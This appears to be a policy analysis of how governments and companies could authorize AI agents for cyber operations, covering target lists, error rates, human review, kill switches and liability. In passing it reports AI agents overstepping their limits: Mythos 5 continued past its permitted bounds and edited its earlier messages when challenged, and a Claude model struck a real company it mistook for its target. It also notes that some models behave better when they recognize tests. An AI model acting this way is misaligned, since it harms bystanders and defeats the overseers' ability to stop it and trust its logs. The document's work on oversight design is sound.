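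The argument is strongest on the defender's own network, where Théron and Kott would have agents fight malware that has already got in. It is weaker for the gang's servers, because a gang that adds one every minute would hardly notice losing one. To keep up, the defenders' agent would have to disable servers as fast as the gang's agent rents them, which would leave no time to find out who else was using them.

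### What existing delegations leave open

Officials wrote the rules for the military and for the August 2026 program with people in mind. The table shows what is publicly known about each part.

| Part | Military operations | August 2026 program |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Activities and countries in an approved plan | Foreign criminal groups, presumed independent of any government |
| Evidence | For four named countries, a finding about the whole campaign | No public standard for linking a server to a group |
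| Effects | Reportedly below a use of force | Nothing likely to kill, seriously injure or amount to a use of force |
| Territory | Countries named in the plan | No public list of countries |
| Duration | No public expiry date | No public expiry date, but separate approval for each package |
| Coordination | Other departments can object, but the Pentagon can proceed | A check with other agencies before each operation |
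| Duty to stop | None public | Stop and notify after exceeding the approved limits |
| Reporting | To Congress within 48 hours, then quarterly and yearly | To the center, and yearly to two White House officials |
| Liability | The United States answers abroad | The same, plus an optional bond of at least $1 million |

AI agents could work under either arrangement. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out in Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* (August 2026) that the White House memorandum does not exclude them.

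People proposed rules for such agents before the agents existed. Caitríona Heinl collected several in a paper for NATO CCD COE's *2014 6th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*. Designers would have to guarantee control over an agent under any circumstances, strictly constrain its behavior, test it carefully and let it operate only on known platforms. Bearman proposes eight guardrails for any AI operations in the August program. Like the earlier rules, they include testing and a way to shut the system down. They also include certification by senior officials, real-time monitoring, tamper-proof logs, fewer permitted targets, stronger penalties and stricter reporting. The overlap suggests that people have long agreed on roughly what an order should require. But nobody has yet shown that a capable agent can meet the 2014 condition of control under any circumstances.

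Standing authority would first have to specify the class of targets. A duty officer who reads "foreign criminal groups" knows without being told that a dental practice is not one. For an agent, it is safer to define the class so that ordinary software can check whether a target belongs to it, such as "servers on the list that the duty officer signed today". A description leaves room for mistakes like that of Claude Opus 4.7, which mistook a real company for its permitted target partly because the names matched.

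The August program's presumption settles doubts about a group's government ties in favor of attacking. That would be especially risky for an agent, which could face thousands of such doubts in a day, while an official might face a few in a week. The safer default is to treat any machine not on the list as off limits. Separate software should enforce the list so that the agent cannot reason its way around it.

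Stuxnet shows that a precise target class can confine malware's effects without human supervision. The malware, reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It also spread accidentally to computers in other countries but had no effect there, because its developers had programmed it to act only on the equipment configuration used at that plant. In the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, the legal scholar Samuli Haataja contrasts it with an imagined "AI Stuxnet" that receives only a goal and works out the steps itself. Its developers would find it much harder to predict what it would do and where.

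### How much evidence is enough?

An order to an agent must specify a measurable error rate, whereas an order to an officer can require reasonable certainty and rely on training for the rest. The acceptable error rate depends on how many innocent machines the agent examines.

Suppose a government agent examines 10,000 suspect machines a day, and 100 of them belong to attackers. It flags 95 percent of the attackers' machines and, by mistake, 1 percent of the other 9,900. The table compares this agent with one that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

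| | 1% error rate | 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' machines flagged per day | 95 | 95 |
| Other machines flagged per day | 99 | About 10 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 51% | 9% |
| Wrong flags per year | About 36,000 | About 3,600 |

If the first agent disabled every machine it flagged, about half of its strikes would hit the wrong machine, even though it judges innocent machines correctly 99 percent of the time. There are 99 innocent machines for every guilty one, so wrongly flagging 1 percent of them leads to about as many wrong strikes as correct ones. To keep wrong strikes below 1 percent of the total, the agent could wrongly flag only about one innocent machine in 10,000.

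Narrowing the target class can help as much as improving the agent. Suppose the order covers only machines that are currently sending commands to infected computers, and this excludes nine-tenths of the innocent machines but none of the attackers'. The share of flags that are wrong then falls to 9 percent with the same agent. But the order would still cover the dentist's computer, because a hijacked machine does send such commands. The innocent machines that remain are the hardest to tell from the attackers' own, so the agent's error rate on them would probably be higher than 1 percent.

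People could review the flags first. At ten minutes each, reviewing 194 flags a day would take about 32 hours, or four eight-hour shifts, which a government could easily afford. But the flags would not arrive evenly, and a large attack could produce hundreds at once, so the queue would be longest when speed mattered most. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they caught nine out of ten wrong flags, about ten a day would still get through, as many as with the better agent and no review.

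The amount of review the agent needs therefore depends on what it does to a flagged machine. If it only blocks the 194 machines from reaching the hospital's network, most owners of the 99 innocent ones will never notice, and a technician can lift the blocks in the morning. If it wipes them, 99 people or businesses lose their data every day. A sensible order might let the agent impose a block that lapses after an hour unless a reviewer confirms it. The agent could then act in seconds, and reviewers would have time to correct it. The agent should wait for a reviewer before doing anything that can't be undone.

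### Effects, territory and duration

Both human arrangements limit effects by forbidding outcomes, such as likely deaths. To obey such a rule, an agent would have to predict what else depends on a machine it knows little about. A list of permitted actions is easier to enforce, because the operators can give the agent a tool that interrupts a connection but not one that deletes files.

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes limits of this kind for an agent defending an electricity substation, which may have to respond within milliseconds to keep a failure from spreading. The agent is allowed to isolate parts of the network, reroute control traffic, block outside addresses and set up decoys, but it needs a person's approval to operate physical switches or change the logic of the protective relays, which disconnect faulty equipment. Even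 the permitted actions could disturb a neighboring utility, possibly across a border. The operators would have to work out how the utilities are connected before switching the agent on, since there would be no time to do so afterward.

An order also needs a limit on the total number of actions. Lin's concern that many small operations could add up to a large one applies even more to software, because it can act without pause. For example, a limit of ten interruptions an hour would contain a systematic error until somebody noticed it.

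A military plan can name the countries where operations may take place, but an internet address doesn't always show where a machine is. If the Netherlands had agreed to brief interruptions, the order could require the hosting company or the Dutch police to confirm that a server was there before it went on the list. If the location was uncertain, the agent would have to leave the server alone. Even tracing an attack into another country can be a problem. Haataja found that only France and Iran had suggested that merely penetrating their systems could violate sovereignty, but the African Union's position would add many more states.

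A fixed expiry date is useful but not enough for an agent, because the developer can change the agent before that date. Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic recreated its own incident, but the next change to a model might not be an improvement. The order should name the model version, tools and instructions it covers, and lapse when any of these changes. Bearman wants officials to certify each system privately after realistic testing and to tell Congress what they decided and why, even when they refuse certification. Notifying Congress of refusals is a good idea, because the committees would learn which systems had failed and could ask whether anyone was using them elsewhere.

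### Coordination, stopping and reporting

An agent that acts in seconds could not wait for the August program's check with other agencies. It would need an automatic check, perhaps against a shared list of servers that the FBI or an intelligence agency is watching. Criminals would want that list, and even if the system returned only yes or no, someone who took over the agent could submit addresses one at a time and learn which gangs were under surveillance. The agencies would probably refuse to connect such a list to thousands of companies' agents. This is another reason to leave action against outside servers to a few government teams.

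The August program relies on companies to stop when they exceed their limits. An agent may continue even when it has the information to see that it should stop, as Mythos 5 did in UK AISI's replay. People and separate systems therefore have to be responsible for stopping the agent. A person should be able to switch it off, monitoring software should block forbidden actions, and its permission should expire every few minutes unless a separate system renews it.

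This expiring permission is a milder version of an idea Heinl relayed in 2014, that an agent should destroy itself if it loses contact. Expiring permission would suit a hospital's agent, which doesn't need to stay hidden, but it would be much harder to apply to an agent like the Army's planned ECHOTRIBBLE, which is supposed to communicate as little as possible.

An agent is hardest to stop if it copies itself onto other people's machines. Stephen Cobb and Andrew Lee of the security company ESET, writing in the same NATO CCD COE volume, considered a virus that would trace attacks to their source and disable the machines responsible. The researcher Vesselin Bontchev had compiled twelve objections to supposedly "good" viruses in 1994, and Cobb and Lee saw problems with this virus on all twelve counts. For example, they doubted its makers could prevent unexpected behavior or keep antivirus programs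 from blocking it, and warned that criminals could reuse the code. ESET sells protection against malware, so it has an interest in the question, but the objections are sound. An order could avoid several of these problems by requiring the agent to run only on its owner's computers.

Reporting would also have to change. The military has 48 hours to notify Congress of an operation, and an agent could take thousands of actions in that time. Because nobody can follow its decisions as they happen, Yazdinejad and colleagues expect oversight to depend on reconstructing them from logs. The agent must not be able to alter those logs, a risk illustrated by Mythos 5, which edited its earlier messages when someone challenged its code. Bearman proposes that the August program's center tell congressional committees about AI operations that exceed their limits, and make as much of that information public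 as possible.

If nobody knew which strikes had hit innocent machines, an agent that was wrong half the time could look successful in every one of these reports. An order could therefore require the operator to notify the owner of every machine the agent disables. The dentist could then complain, and someone could count the complaints. The notice might also reach the gang, but the gang will already know its server has stopped working.

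### Who pays for the agent's mistakes?

Haataja concludes that a state would breach the rules on force or sovereignty even if its agent caused the prohibited effects by accident, because those rules do not depend on intent. Only the rule against intervention requires an intention to coerce.

Within a country, everyone can avoid responsibility more easily. If no operator approves the action, Yazdinejad and colleagues note, responsibility is spread among the system's designers, vendors, operators and owners. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, illustrates the scale with Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents where about 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each. An order should therefore name one official responsible for the authorization and one organization to pay for damage.

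Heinl also reported a suggestion that designers put signatures or watermarks in an agent's code so that others can identify it. She doubted that criminals or hostile states would comply. But if a lawful defender signed its agent, anyone the agent harmed would at least know whom to ask for compensation.

Requiring operators to compensate every innocent owner, even without proof of carelessness, would give them a strong reason to reduce errors and would show whether an agent was worth using. At $1,000 for each wrong strike, the less accurate agent in the example would cost its operator about $36 million a year in compensation. A $1 million bond, the minimum in the August program, would cover about ten days of those payments, so Bearman is right to want stronger penalties for companies that use AI.

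### Which steps could an agent take alone?

An order that simply authorized "active defense" would be far too broad. For government operations, the European think tank interface defines the term to include everything from making internet providers block traffic to taking over the attackers' command servers. An order to an agent should instead name each permitted measure.

Standing authority for blocking and decoys is easy to defend. The owner has the right to do both, and Haataja finds that international law allows states to use autonomous systems whose effects stay within their own territory. The main exception is equipment that lives or essential services depend on. The hospital's agent may disconnect an infected office computer at once, but a nurse or technician should decide whether it disconnects a patient monitor.

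The important decision with a tracking beacon is where to plant the marked file, and that is rarely urgent. A lawyer can approve the beacon's design in advance and leave the agent to place copies around the hospital's network. A beacon signals only from machines where someone has opened the file, so it would not affect most strangers. Signals from a thief's laptop would still be legally doubtful, and the agent should not follow the signal into that laptop.

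An agent could also send complaints to hosting companies without asking anyone. It could deliver the evidence within seconds and leave the host to decide whether to suspend the server. Since the host knows its customer, its review is a better check than another look at the hospital's own data. But a host that received 99 mistaken complaints a day would soon stop reading them, so the order should limit how many the agent sends. If the host used software to grant every request automatically, nobody would be checking the evidence. Lawyers should continue to handle applications to a court, because a judge who hears only one side relies on them to be careful. Even then, a court order can go as wrong as Microsoft's did with No-IP.

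A company cannot authorize its agent to enter an attacker's machine because the company itself has no such authority. Under the August program, it could use an agent only for operations that the directors had already approved. A government has more freedom. Its most defensible order would let an agent interrupt servers for up to an hour, provided that a person had checked them that day and the countries where they were located had agreed. The agent would choose only when to act. Its speed could still be useful, because it could interrupt thirty of a gang's servers at once, before the gang could move its work from one to another.

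Every destructive action should require a human decision. Once a server is offline, wiping it is seldom urgent, and the wipe can't be undone if the server turns out to belong to a bystander, such as a dentist. In a war, a commander may have authority to destroy a whole class of military targets, but an agent acting under that authority would still have to tell military servers from civilian ones, and the authority would not make it any better at doing so.

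### Where an agent is not like an officer

Even a careful order treats the agent somewhat like an officer, which can mislead. An officer can refuse to attack a clinic. Models sometimes refuse too, but Anthropic's reruns with its internal model suggest that nobody should rely on them to do so. An officer can also be afraid of a court-martial, while an agent has no career to lose. A court can still punish the people who deployed the agent, which gives them a reason to test it properly. They can put it through the same scenario thousands of times, which would be impossible with an officer, though some models recognize tests and may behave better in them.

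Unlike a thousand officers, a thousand copies of one model will make many of the same mistakes, so having a second agent check the first may catch few of them. In the invented example, an independent check with the same 1 percent error rate would reduce the wrong flags from 99 a day to about one, but a second copy might repeat nearly all 99. A different model would help only if it made different mistakes, and a different kind of evidence, such as the hosting company's customer records, would probably help more. One advantage of copies is that engineers can correct all of them within a day of finding a flaw, whereas retraining a thousand officers takes months.

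Attackers can also steer an agent. Oesch and colleagues describe an experiment in which defenders detected that an attacker was an AI agent and changed their system's responses to make the agent fail. Attackers could do the same to a defender's agent, and if they obtained a copy, they could practice on it until they could reliably make it strike a third party. Heinl reported the view that the risk of automated retaliation hitting an innocent party was "too high".

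The best protection is to require evidence that the attacker does not control, and to limit the agent to actions that would do little harm if misused. If a criminal tricks the hospital's agent into blocking a pharmacy, a phone call can fix the problem. If the agent could wipe the pharmacy's server, the criminal could use it to destroy the pharmacy's data.

Two automated defenders could provoke each other. Suppose the hospital's agent interrupts a bank's server, and the bank's agent responds by interrupting one of the hospital's. If each takes a second to respond, they could carry out 3,600 actions in an hour. Oona Hathaway, a legal scholar, argued in the NATO CCD COE volume that the law is right to make states absorb some minor uses of force, because letting them answer every one with force could lead to endless retaliation. Her argument was about governments, but a similar rule would work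 for software. The order could let an agent act once against a given owner and then require it to call a person. If even one of the two agents followed this rule, the exchange would end after at most three actions. Agents that could only block traffic on their own networks would do less harm still, because they would end up disconnected from each other.

Finally, some legal conditions need judgment at the time of the response. Haataja imagines a system called Chaos, which one state uses to trace attacks from another and disrupt the machines behind them. To use force lawfully in self-defense, Chaos would have to attribute the attack to the other state and establish that it was serious enough to count as an armed attack. It would also have to establish that neither blocking the attack nor diplomacy would be enough, and keep its response proportionate. Haataja thinks programmers could build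 in some of these thresholds, but he thinks others involve "complex political and strategic factors that are not amenable to coding".

Haataja gives a harder case in which Chaos finds hidden malware in the power grid while the two countries are close to conflict. Whether an attack is imminent depends partly on relations between the governments. Force may also be unnecessary, because Chaos could delete the malware instead.

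A modern language model can discuss diplomacy and write a competent legal analysis, so programmers no longer have to write a rule for every such judgment, and supporters of wider authority could cite this in their favor. Officers should use that help, but the decision also commits a government to a political risk, and someone with the authority to accept that risk should make it. *Legal and ethical implications of autonomous cyber capabilities* (Stroppa, 2023) similarly called for retaining human control in cyberspace. For the server in Rotterdam, an agent could assemble the evidence, call the hosting company, list what else seems to run on the machine and draft the notice to the Dutch government within a few minutes. The duty officer could then spend ten minutes on the decision.
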